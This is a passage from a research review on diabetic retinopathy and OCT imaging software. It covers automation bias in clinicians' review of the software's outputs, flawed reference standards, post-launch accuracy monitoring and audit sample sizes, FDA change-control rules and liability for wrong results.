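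A reviewer who makes the same mistake as the software might have made it anyway. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared eight pathologists' diagnoses of the same cases with and without software. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, they had also been wrong without the software, and in the other 12 they had changed from right to wrong. Across the whole study, 477 readings changed from wrong to right.

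Review failed in all 93 cases, but counting them all as automation bias would exaggerate that bias nearly eightfold. A case that is hard for the software may also be hard for a person reading it alone. A study of review therefore needs to record how readers would have answered without the software, and to report results separately for correct and incorrect software outputs.

### Reading photographs with the software's answer

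Sayres and colleagues (2019) reported an early Google test with retinal photographs in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology, ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs for diabetic retinopathy. They worked without software, with the software's suggested grade, or with that grade and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it.

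Ophthalmology 360's *More on Deep Learning Algorithms to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that ophthalmologists' average sensitivity rose from 79% unaided to 88% with the software's grade and 89% with both the grade and the heatmap. Specificity was 97%, 96% and 96%, respectively. However, the review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that assistance reduced accuracy for patients without diabetic retinopathy. The averages show that the software helped overall, but not how often the ophthalmologists caught its mistakes.

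*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, a German study from 2025, tested six ophthalmologists, three of whom were co-authors. They looked for any sign of diabetic retinopathy in photographs of healthy eyes and eyes with mild or moderate disease. The researchers selected the images so that the software was wrong on 15 of every 60. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 61.1% without help to 75.8% when they saw the software's answer, and to 78.6% when it also drew boxes around suspicious areas.

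When the software was wrong, its answer had no significant effect on the readers' accuracy, and the researchers concluded that its errors did no harm. But six people reading 15 such images make only 90 readings in each condition, so a fall of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected. The software alone was 75% accurate by design, so adding an ophthalmologist improved the result by only about one to four points.

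In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma* (Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues, 2025), 45 ophthalmologists assessed 120 photographs as showing no, mild, moderate or severe glaucoma. At least a week later, they saw the photographs again with answers from a simulated AI system. 30% of those answers were deliberately wrong by one severity level.

Overall accuracy rose from 48.4% on the first reading to 59.6% with assistance. When the system was wrong, accuracy did not differ significantly from the first reading, so on average wrong answers removed the benefit of assistance but did no measurable further harm. Wrong answers misled trainees more than experts. Trainees correctly recognised 84.6% of healthy eyes when the system was right but 51.5% when it suggested mild glaucoma, compared with 89.7% and 81.0% for experts. Readers took slightly longer when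 the answer was wrong (9.3 seconds against 8.5), which suggests that some of them noticed a conflict.

Reviewers' average accuracy can also rise even as they make many new mistakes. In *Towards Accountable AI in Eye Disease Diagnosis*, 23 of 24 clinicians graded AMD better with software, but the study's results do not show how many individual readings got worse. *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians* gives those counts for four doctors from specialties other than ophthalmology. Their average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 64.7%, with 751 readings improving and 189 getting worse. Some of the 189 may reflect ordinary inconsistency, because people do not always give the same answer when they see an image twice.

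### Reading OCT scans with diagnoses and outlines

In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) tested how experts review software output for OCT scans. Thirty optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital each diagnosed 30 cases. They had no software for ten cases, saw its suggested diagnoses for another ten, and saw both its suggested diagnoses and its coloured outlines of features such as fluid for the last ten. The researchers deliberately chose many cases in which the software was wrong or undecided.

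The optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis in 81% of readings without the software, 75% when they saw its diagnosis, and 68% when they also saw the outlines. The table splits the assisted readings by whether the software's diagnosis was right and also includes the experiments with planted errors.

| Readers and task | Correct when software was right | Correct when software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
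| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Trainee ophthalmologists, glaucoma photographs | 66.5% | 41.5% |
| Expert ophthalmologists, glaucoma photographs | 62.3% | 52.7% |
| Optometrists, OCT with diagnosis | 94.8% | 27.8% |
| Optometrists, OCT with diagnosis and outlines | 82.9% | 33.3% |

The OCT rows need a different interpretation because the software's errors were real, and the cases it got wrong may have been hard for people too. The published counts still suggest that its diagnosis misled some optometrists. When they saw the diagnosis, they were right in 199 of the 210 readings where the software was right and 25 of the 90 where it was wrong (28%). Without software, they were right in 242 of 300 readings of matched cases. If they were right in no more than 199 of the 210 easier readings without help,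 they must have been right in at least 43 of the other 90 (48%).

The software's outlines also led some optometrists away from its correct diagnoses. In one case, the software correctly diagnosed dry AMD but outlined small dark spaces as fluid, and 11 of the 30 optometrists diagnosed wet AMD. In another, it classed the retina as normal but marked a trace of epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of scar-like tissue on the retina's surface, and seven optometrists diagnosed that condition. The marked features may have been real but too slight to matter. When the optometrists saw the outlines, they reported more trust in the software but agreed with its correct diagnoses less often.

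Faint membranes also caused disagreement in Fong, Wong and colleagues' *PAIR* (2026). Three eye doctors who were not retina specialists read 202 scans with PathFinder, software built into a Zeiss scanner that marks suspicious B-scans. Retina specialists read the same scans without it and classed 30 as normal. In 13 of those 30 scans, the three doctors made a total of 30 positive diagnoses, 40% of which were epiretinal membrane. The shared software may explain why the three doctors so often disagreed with the specialists about the same eyes. But they never read the scans without PathFinder, so the study does not show how much of the disagreement came from the software and how much from their own tendencies.

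Two of the doctors said they were very confident in at least 96% of their diagnoses. One of them agreed with the specialists least of the three doctors, with a kappa of 0.54 (1 is perfect agreement). A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which results need another look. Agreement on referral was even lower for two of the doctors, with kappas of 0.24 and 0.34. The referral comparison was not entirely fair, because the doctors knew how well each patient could see and the specialists did not.

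### The RAZORBILL study

Holz and colleagues designed RAZORBILL to test marked scans on a much larger scale. They planned to collect OCT scans from 720 people receiving injections for wet AMD at about 20 centres in five countries. Six ophthalmologists would review each scan twice, eight weeks apart, once unmarked and once with fluid and retinal layers outlined and measured by software. The software came from RetinAI, which also made the Swiss fluid detector described earlier. Employees of the drug company Novartis helped design the study.

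The reviewers judged only whether the disease was active, although the design paper's full title is about whether marking improves treatment decisions. Kortuem, Zarranz-Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-enhanced three-dimensional OCT scans on disease activity assessment*, found no significant effect, with an odds ratio of 1.078 (p = 0.229), where 1 means no difference.

The abstract describes 0.759 and 0.772 as the odds of finding active disease with and without marking, but dividing the first by the second gives 0.98. The numbers are consistent if they are probabilities and the odds ratio compares unmarked scans with marked ones. The reviewers would then have found active disease in about 77% of unmarked scans and 76% of marked ones, giving odds of 0.772 / 0.228 = 3.39 and 0.759 / 0.241 = 3.15, and a ratio of about 1.08.

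The coloured outlines did not make reviewers more consistent either. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.402 without them and 0.416 with them. The main analysis compared how often reviewers found active disease, not how often they were right, so correct outlines could have improved some judgements and wrong ones worsened others without changing the overall rate. The result is still evidence against assuming that outlines make clinicians better at judging wet AMD.

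### Reference standards that hide shared errors

Researchers can count the errors that reviewers catch only if they have a separate source for the right answer. In *Comparison of AI-based retinal fluid monitoring in neovascular age-related macular degeneration*, Michl, Gerendas and colleagues (2025) scored 17 eye care professionals, from retina specialists to orthoptists, against the measurements of the software itself, the EU-approved Vienna Fluid Monitor. The professionals looked for fluid in 124 pairs of scans from consecutive visits without seeing those measurements.

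Judged against the software's output, the five professional groups detected intraretinal fluid with sensitivities of 81–95% and subretinal fluid with sensitivities of 89–98%. Michl and colleagues concluded that people did not match the software. The study could not have shown otherwise, because it counted a person who correctly disagreed with the software as wrong. Two ophthalmologists had checked the software's outlines and found none that needed excluding, which offers some reassurance. However, for intraretinal fluid, the software agreed with the professional groups (kappas of 0.69–0.82) about as well as the groups agreed with each other (0.70–0.87), so the study does not establish that the software was more accurate.

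One pair of scans shows how a reviewer might wrongly overrule a measurement. The software measured an increase of about 100 nanolitres in subretinal fluid, but most of the professionals saw a decrease. A large pocket had shrunk, and Michl and colleagues suggest that people underestimated the many thin pockets elsewhere.

Shared errors can also go unnoticed when experts examine only disagreements. Rothaus and colleagues had a senior reader settle the cases where the software and the treating clinician differed about wet AMD. If both made the same mistake, the senior reader never saw the scan and the software's answer counted as correct.

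Baltay and colleagues used knee X-rays to measure how much the reference labels can affect the measured benefit of software. Fifty-one secondary-school students looked for arthritis with and without software trained on labels from a public collection. Judged by that collection's labels, the software raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees considered 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The students were not clinicians and the panel members often disagreed, so the size of the effect may not apply to eye clinics. But reference grades can also exaggerate the software's benefit there if they contain the same mistakes that the software learned.

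### Correcting the software's own outlines

Hasan and colleagues used the software's output as the starting point for their reference standard. They tested Skopix, a fluid-measuring tool from NetraMind Innovations, on 98 OCT volumes from one American centre. Of these, 31 were of eyes with wet AMD, 25 with DME and 42 with macular telangiectasia type 2 (MacTel), a disease that leaves cavities in the retina. The software had not been trained on any of the scans.

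Two graders corrected the software's outlines where they thought it necessary, and a senior specialist reviewed their disagreements. Any error the graders overlooked became part of the reference and counted as agreement. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring or automation bias may have inflated the results. They used this method because outlining every B-scan from scratch would have taken too long, and they recommend a future test with independently drawn outlines.

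The volumes below are averages in cubic millimetres. In MacTel, the "fluid" labels refer to cavities in the inner and outer retina.

| Disease and type of fluid | Software | After correction | Difference | Correlation | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet AMD, intraretinal | 0.229 | 0.255 | −0.026 | 0.997 | 0.829 |
| Wet AMD, subretinal | 0.555 | 0.832 | −0.276 | 0.994 | 0.922 |
| DME, intraretinal | 1.974 | 3.110 | −1.136 | 0.942 | 0.858 |
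| DME, subretinal | 0.273 | 0.218 | +0.055 | 0.954 | 0.941 |
| MacTel, intraretinal | 0.282 | 0.292 | −0.010 | 0.946 | 0.908 |
| MacTel, subretinal | 0.298 | 0.264 | +0.034 | 0.904 | 0.970 |

In DME, the software's intraretinal volumes correlated strongly with the corrected ones (0.942) but were too low by an average of 1.136 cubic millimetres, or 37% of the corrected volume. Correlation measures how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line, whatever its slope, so software that always reported exactly half the true volume would have a perfect correlation of 1.

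Multiplying the published correlation by the ratio of the two standard deviations (0.942 × 2.073 / 3.776) gives an estimated slope of about 0.52. For each additional cubic millimetre of fluid in the corrected outlines, the software measured only about half a cubic millimetre more. If treatment reduced a patient's fluid from 6 to 4 cubic millimetres, the software would typically show a fall of about 1 cubic millimetre instead of 2.

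Individual errors also varied widely. The differences had a standard deviation of 1.953 cubic millimetres, so about 95% should lie between 4.96 too low and 2.69 too high. The discussion says that correlation does not prove agreement, but the abstract describes the overall bias as "minimal", so a clinic that read only the abstract could miss the size of these errors.

The underestimate is also not apparent from the Dice coefficient of 0.858. If the researchers had calculated the coefficient from all the fluid combined, with a total of 1.974 against 3.110, it could not have exceeded 0.78 even with perfect overlap. The published score must therefore be an average in which a B-scan with little fluid can count as much as one with a lot.

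The graders added more than a third of the final intraretinal volume in DME, so they did not simply accept the software's outlines. Anchoring may still have kept them from adding enough, or from noticing small pockets that the software had missed completely. Having graders outline a random sample of B-scans from scratch would show how much the software's outlines influenced them, and would take far less work than outlining all 7,000 or so.

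### When clinicians accept an outline

A clinician's acceptance of an outline also doesn't measure its accuracy. Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested the segmentation software behind the system that Carmichael's optometrists used. Specialists preferred or accepted the software's outlines in 73% of scans, but accuracy scores did not reliably predict how specialists ranked the outlines. Hasan and colleagues report that the software's average Dice coefficients against human graders were 0.43 for intraretinal fluid and 0.78 for subretinal fluid.

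Dice scores and specialists' judgements can differ for good reason. Dice heavily penalises a slight shift in the edge of a tiny cyst, which a specialist may rightly ignore. But a specialist may also accept a neat outline that omits a small new pocket of fluid. A clinic that records only whether clinicians accept the software's output cannot tell these two cases apart.

### Remedies and their evidence

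Requiring people to answer before they see the software's output ensures that they look at the image for themselves and gives researchers a record of every change of mind. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) used this order in a reader study with 154 retinal photographs. However, people can still abandon a correct answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points.

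This supports reading images before seeing the software's answer as a way to measure automation bias, but it does not show that reading first reduces the bias. Showing that would require a comparison with people who see the answer from the start. Reading first also loses much of the time that assistance could save, because someone must examine every image in full.

Showing reviewers explanations or outlines has had mixed results. In the German study, accuracy on mild DR rose from 48.3% without help to 61.7% with the software's answer and 73.3% with boxes, although the last increase could be due to chance. Boxes also reduced the average reading time from 15.2 to 11.7 seconds. Outlines made the Moorfields optometrists less accurate and had no detectable effect in RAZORBILL. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes another experiment, in which clinicians who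 saw systematically biased predictions were 61.7% accurate and adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, which was not a significant difference. Boxes around microaneurysms may help because a reader can check each one quickly, whereas an outline of every trace of fluid leaves the reader to decide which traces matter.

Warnings alone are weak protection against the software's errors. The 2026 review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

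There is better evidence for withholding doubtful predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians diagnosed cases that the software got wrong. They were 63% accurate alone, 53% with the software's predictions and 62% when it withheld doubtful ones. However, withholding predictions also led to more missed diagnoses. A screening service that uses uncertainty flags therefore needs to check that graders do not assume a patient is healthy because a result is missing.

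Experienced reviewers are often less swayed by wrong outputs. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as clearly normal without software, but only seven of 30 when the software falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal both times. However, experience made no significant difference among the Moorfields optometrists, and even the most experienced mammogram readers made many more mistakes when the software's suggestion was wrong.

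A second reviewer helps most when they do not know the software's result or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose the software misses disease in 100 images and the first reviewer catches 60. A second reviewer who works independently and catches 60% of the remaining 40 would leave 16 missed. If seeing the earlier negative answers reduced that rate to 20%, 32 would be missed. Even an independent second reviewer may catch fewer than 60%, because the images the first reviewer missed are the hardest ones.

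Evidence from children's X-rays supports taking it seriously when several reviewers disagree with the software. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists disagreed with the software on 86 occasions and were right on 76. But no screening service could have five people read every image, and this count leaves out the software's errors that most of the radiologists accepted.

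English screening already uses second graders, and the proposed triage design would send them the photographs that the software flags. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) identifies three products that matched human graders' sensitivity for referable DR but flagged more people without it. The review recommends measuring how those extra referrals affect second graders. As mentioned earlier, a flag could lead graders to see disease in healthy eyes, but many false alarms might also make them too ready to dismiss real disease.

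A service can test its own reviewers by adding images with known answers to their normal workload, including some with wrong software outputs, and counting how many of the errors they catch. The planted-error experiments show that this method can reveal automation bias, but they did not test whether using it regularly makes reviewers more careful. A small number of test cases also gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. At two planted errors a week, reaching 50 would take almost six months.

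## Monitoring, software updates and responsibility after launch

Manufacturers generally lock medical AI when it goes on sale, so the same photograph always produces the same answer. Its accuracy in a clinic can still change, because the cameras, the patients and eventually the software change. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on overseeing medical AI after launch, notes that current rules provide no systematic response when performance drifts.

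### Why accuracy changes

A clinic may replace its camera, or its existing one may drift out of calibration. New staff may take blurrier pictures. A programme that extends to older patients will include more people with cataracts. A programme that has run for several years will find fewer advanced cases, because earlier rounds of screening have already sent those patients to specialists. The remaining disease is milder, so sensitivity can fall even if the software stays the same.

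Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* that an update meant to improve a product may make it worse. Leaving software unchanged is also risky, because cameras and patients may change after the algorithm is trained. The Italian hospital in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* used an algorithm in 2025 that its developers had trained in 2015 and 2018, at least seven years earlier.

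Measured sensitivity can also fall sharply when a service switches grading scales, even if the software has not changed. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a test of IDx-DR on photographs from routine diabetes care in the Netherlands. Sensitivity for referable DR was 91% when specialists graded by the European EURODIAB criteria, but 68% when they used the international scale.

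### What a clinic can watch

The easiest measure to track is the share of patients who test positive. Suppose a clinic screens 500 people a month, 10% of them have referable DR, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The clinic should see about 90 positive results a month, and the number would usually vary by chance between 73 and 107. If specificity fell to 80%, the number would rise to 135 and staff would notice quickly. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the number would drop only to 80, which is within the usual monthly range.

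After a full year, the clinic would see the fall in sensitivity in its results, with 960 positives instead of 1,080. By then, 180 people with referable DR would have gone home with a negative result, instead of 60. The clinic would also have to rule out a healthier group of patients as the cause of the shortfall.

The share of unreadable photographs responds faster to problems, and staff can measure it without grading any images. A sudden rise at one site suggests a dirty lens, a camera fault or an operator who needs more training. Some products do not provide this figure. The Italian tool, for example, has no "ungradable" result and labelled most poor photographs "suspected", so staff would have to detect a camera fault from a rise in the positive rate.

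If specialists' reports reach the clinic, it can count how many referrals were false alarms. It cannot directly measure missed cases from these reports, because most patients with negative results never see a specialist. However, when a patient turns up with advanced disease soon after a negative result, the clinic can have someone regrade the earlier photographs to find out whether the software missed visible disease.

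Regrading a random sample of photographs is the most direct way to measure missed cases. Clinics that use autonomous tools have to organise this deliberately. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals normally audit disagreements between radiologists, but cannot do this when no radiologist reads the image.

### How many photographs to regrade

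Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of noticing that sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. A standard formula gives the number of people with the disease whom the sample must contain:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The values 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If one patient in ten has the disease, the auditor must regrade photographs from about 700 people to find 70 cases. At the Italian hospital, where 2.4% of patients had referable DR, the auditor would need about 2,900 patients, nearly three times as many as the hospital screened in eight months.

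| Fall in sensitivity | Cases needed | Patients to regrade, 10% diseased | 2.4% diseased | 1% diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | about 250 | 2,500 | 10,400 | 25,000 |
| 90% to 80% | about 70 | 700 | 2,900 | 7,000 |
| 90% to 70% | about 20 | 200 | 830 | 2,000 |

The last column roughly describes proliferative DR. A single clinic could regrade every photograph and still go years without noticing a serious decline in detection of the most dangerous disease. Regrading only the negative results saves little work, since more than four in five patients test negative.

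Pooling photographs from many clinics gives a large enough sample, but averaging can hide a fault at one site. Checking software updates takes less effort. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* recommends that clinics keep a set of reference images and run the software on it at regular intervals. The set can include as many severe cases as clinics can find, so it matters much less that these cases are rare. Because the images stay the same, this method tests only the software and would not reveal a problem with a new camera.

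### What post-launch studies have found

*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI tools had a plan for surveillance after launch.

Google's system in India is an exception. The Aravind eye hospitals in Tamil Nadu have used it to screen more than 600,000 people. About once a quarter, the company drew a random sample of roughly 400 photographs from all users of the software. Brant and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, analysed the Aravind photographs in these samples taken between January 2019 and July 2023, one from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph.

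For severe or proliferative DR, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% (95% interval 92.6–99.2%) and a specificity of 96.4% (95.7–97.0%). It graded four of these patients too low, as moderate, but that grade still qualified them for referral. The software therefore failed to refer none of the 146 people with severe or proliferative DR, and 3.7% (about 15) of a wider group of 398 that also included people with DME.

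Four errors and a rate of 97.0% imply about 134 cases, not 146. The software probably rejected the photographs of the other 12 or so patients, who then qualified for referral because their photographs were ungradable. The perfect referral record therefore depended partly on the rule that everyone with an unreadable photograph must see a specialist.

Under that rule, the software could not grade 20.9% of photographs, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. It rejected at least 351 photographs that the ophthalmologists could read, and almost a third of those from people over 60.

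Brant and colleagues estimate that the software has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative DR, assuming that it missed none. It missed none of the 146 cases in the study, but the true rate of missed referrals could still be as high as 2.5%, or about 550 of 22,200 people. The study also included only photographs on which all three ophthalmologists reached a consensus, which may have removed some of the hardest ones.

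The main results combine more than four years of samples, so they cannot show whether accuracy rose or fell. Each quarter's Aravind sample contained only about eight people with severe or proliferative disease, too few to tell whether a single miss was chance or the start of a serious decline.

*Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Riotto, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) reports on how IDx-DR performed in the screening service of a hospital in Lausanne, Switzerland. The hospital evaluated the software on 1,350 patients between January 2021 and January 2023. An earlier examination had found no diabetic retinopathy in any of them, and the hospital had excluded people with lens defects that might spoil the photographs. The software still gave no result for 209 patients (15.5%).

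Two retinal specialists agreed with all 795 of the software's negative results. Of the 346 people whom the software graded as having diabetic retinopathy, 219 had none. It graded 102 people as having moderate or severe disease, and the specialists confirmed moderate disease in four. Overgrading also led to more tests. Of the 285 people graded too high, 266 had fluorescein angiography, in which staff inject a dye to photograph the retina's blood vessels.

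Riotto and colleagues conclude that clinicians can fully trust the software's negative results. The evidence is good for mild disease in these low-risk patients, since the software flagged all 127 people with any DR. But only four of them had moderate disease and none had severe disease. Detecting all four moderate cases is compatible with a true sensitivity of 40% for moderate disease.

The largest of these studies of routine use outside India compared Spanish patients before and after general practitioners began using the tool NaIA-RD. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that the doctors' sensitivity rose among more than 42,000 patients, while specificity stayed high. This design cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period, such as training.

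### How an authorised product may change

The IDx-DR clearances of 2021 and 2022 illustrate the change protocol that FDA requires. According to Innolitics' copy of the 2021 summary, the protocol sets the level of change at which the company must file a new 510(k) before releasing the modified software. The concern is that a modified algorithm might produce different false positives or false negatives.

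The 2021 version mainly changed the user interface, with step-by-step on-screen instructions and feedback on image quality during the examination. In 2022 the company replaced the classifier that checks whether photographs are good enough to analyse. The company tested the new version on stored photographs of 850 people from the original trial, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*.

| | Earlier version | 2022 version |
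|---|---|---|
| Result from first photographs, without drops | 533 of 850 (62.7%) | 552 of 850 (64.9%) |
| Result from final photographs | 819 of 850 (96.4%) | 809 of 850 (95.2%) |
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 171 of 195 (87.7%) |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 553 of 614 (90.1%) |
| Sensitivity if "no result" counts as a miss | 173 of 203 (85.2%) | 171 of 203 (84.2%) |

The new version accepted more first attempts, which saves time and eye drops, but gave ten fewer people a final result. The comparison of final photographs probably favours the earlier version, because staff in the trial had retaken photographs in response to that version's quality check, and the new version could only judge the photographs that resulted.

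Retesting on stored photographs is quick, and it compares both versions on the same patients. But a company that keeps adjusting its software and testing it on the same 850 people may end up fitting the software to those people. Photographs from 2017 also give no information about today's patients.

Extending a retinal imaging tool to a new camera usually requires testing it on new photographs. FDA first cleared EyeArt for one Canon model. To add a second Canon model and a Topcon camera, Eyenuk submitted another 510(k) with a new study of 336 eyes from 171 people, according to Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0*.

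Manufacturers can now ask FDA to approve future changes at the same time as the product, using a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) contains the current rules for these plans. A plan describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and the methods for developing and testing them. The manufacturer can then release each change without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

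For a DR classifier, a plan might specify a camera the company wants to add, the number of patients with DR it will photograph and the lowest acceptable sensitivity. The company could use the plan to release the update only if the software met that target. The December 2024 version of the guidance says that a product changed in breach of its plan would generally be "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell.

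That version also allows for updates that install automatically and changes that differ between clinics. Local changes could suit the software to a clinic's own cameras and patients. But two clinics with the same product might then be running different software, and an independent test of one clinic's software would provide little evidence about the other's.

Fibresolve, a lung-diagnosis tool, has already changed under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the update had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original product and perform no worse in subgroups.

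Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Among plans that explained how users would learn of changes, 70% relied on new labelling or instructions and 33% on a notice in the software. A clinic that does not reread the device's instructions could therefore miss an update. FDA's entry for iPredict-DR, cleared in July 2026, shows no authorised PCCP.

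FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime has been in draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

In the European Union, an update may count as a significant change and require a new conformity assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost often leads manufacturers to leave their models unchanged after launch. The proposed reform would introduce plans like the American ones, but these can cover only changes the manufacturer foresees when it applies.

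### Incident and recall records

The FDA's summary page for diabetic retinopathy (DR) detection software lists one adverse event report, from 2025, with problem codes for glaucoma and increased pressure in the eye. The codes do not establish that the software caused harm. The patient might have taken a negative DR result to mean that their eyes were healthy, which is a risk DR software poses to people with other eye diseases, but that is speculation.

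The page covers products from three manufacturers and predates the clearance of iPredict-DR. OCT measurement tools generally belong to other categories, and products sold only outside the United States would not appear. The 2021 and 2022 IDx-DR summaries each state that the preceding version had not had a design-related recall, but they do not cover later years or other products.

One report is far fewer than the errors these tools must have made. Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million American patients that recorded 3,440 uses of the billing code for AI-based DR screening between 2019 and 2023. If 10% of the people screened had referable DR and the software had 90% sensitivity, it would have missed about 34 cases, but the FDA page lists no report from those years.

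Most missed cases produce no evidence that anyone could report. The patient feels well and goes home, and if a specialist finds disease two years later, it may have developed in the meantime. A miss may not look like a malfunction either, because the label already warns that the software misses some cases. *AEGIS* notes that a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so FDA's database cannot capture it.

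American manufacturers and hospitals must report serious injuries linked to a device, but doctors' offices, where much of this screening takes place, do not have to. The chest X-ray paper warns against relying on incident reports because reporting rates for medical devices are typically low.

### Who answers for a wrong result

It is hard to hold a clinician responsible when only an autonomous tool has analysed a photograph and misread it. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability in its contracts, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. The American Medical Association wants this to be normal, and under its 2019 policy developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses that result directly from the software and should carry insurance for it.

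A clinic cannot assume that its supplier has agreed to this. The FDA states in its clearance letters for IDx-DR that it does not evaluate contract liability warranties, so authorisation does not establish who will pay. Even a generous contract only divides the cost between the company and the clinic, and a patient may still sue either of them. The contract would not normally cover the clinic's own mistakes, such as using an unapproved camera, screening someone who already has symptoms or failing to pass on a positive result.

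The clinician is usually responsible for a diagnosis made with an assistive tool, even if the software was wrong. The arguments for this rule are that the clinician, unlike the developer, can examine the patient, and that it gives clinicians a reason to check the output. But the Moorfields optometrists, who could check the output, were usually wrong when the software was. Some faults are also almost impossible to see from one patient's scan. A doctor could hardly be expected to discover that a tool records only half of each change in fluid, but its manufacturer could find this out by testing it.

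European law is moving more responsibility to manufacturers. The revised Product Liability Directive extends no-fault liability to software, including AI, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Showing a defect may be difficult, because even software that works as described misses some cases. Evidence that sensitivity had fallen well below the published figure would support a patient's case better than a single miss, but only regular monitoring produces such evidence.

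Someone therefore also has to be responsible for the monitoring. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that manufacturers and clinics explicitly divide this work when they agree the purchase. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* advises clinics to name the accountable clinician and institution, and to record the software version and output for every decision. Without the version number, nobody can later establish which software produced a disputed result. IDx-DR has displayed its version number on screen since the 2022 update.
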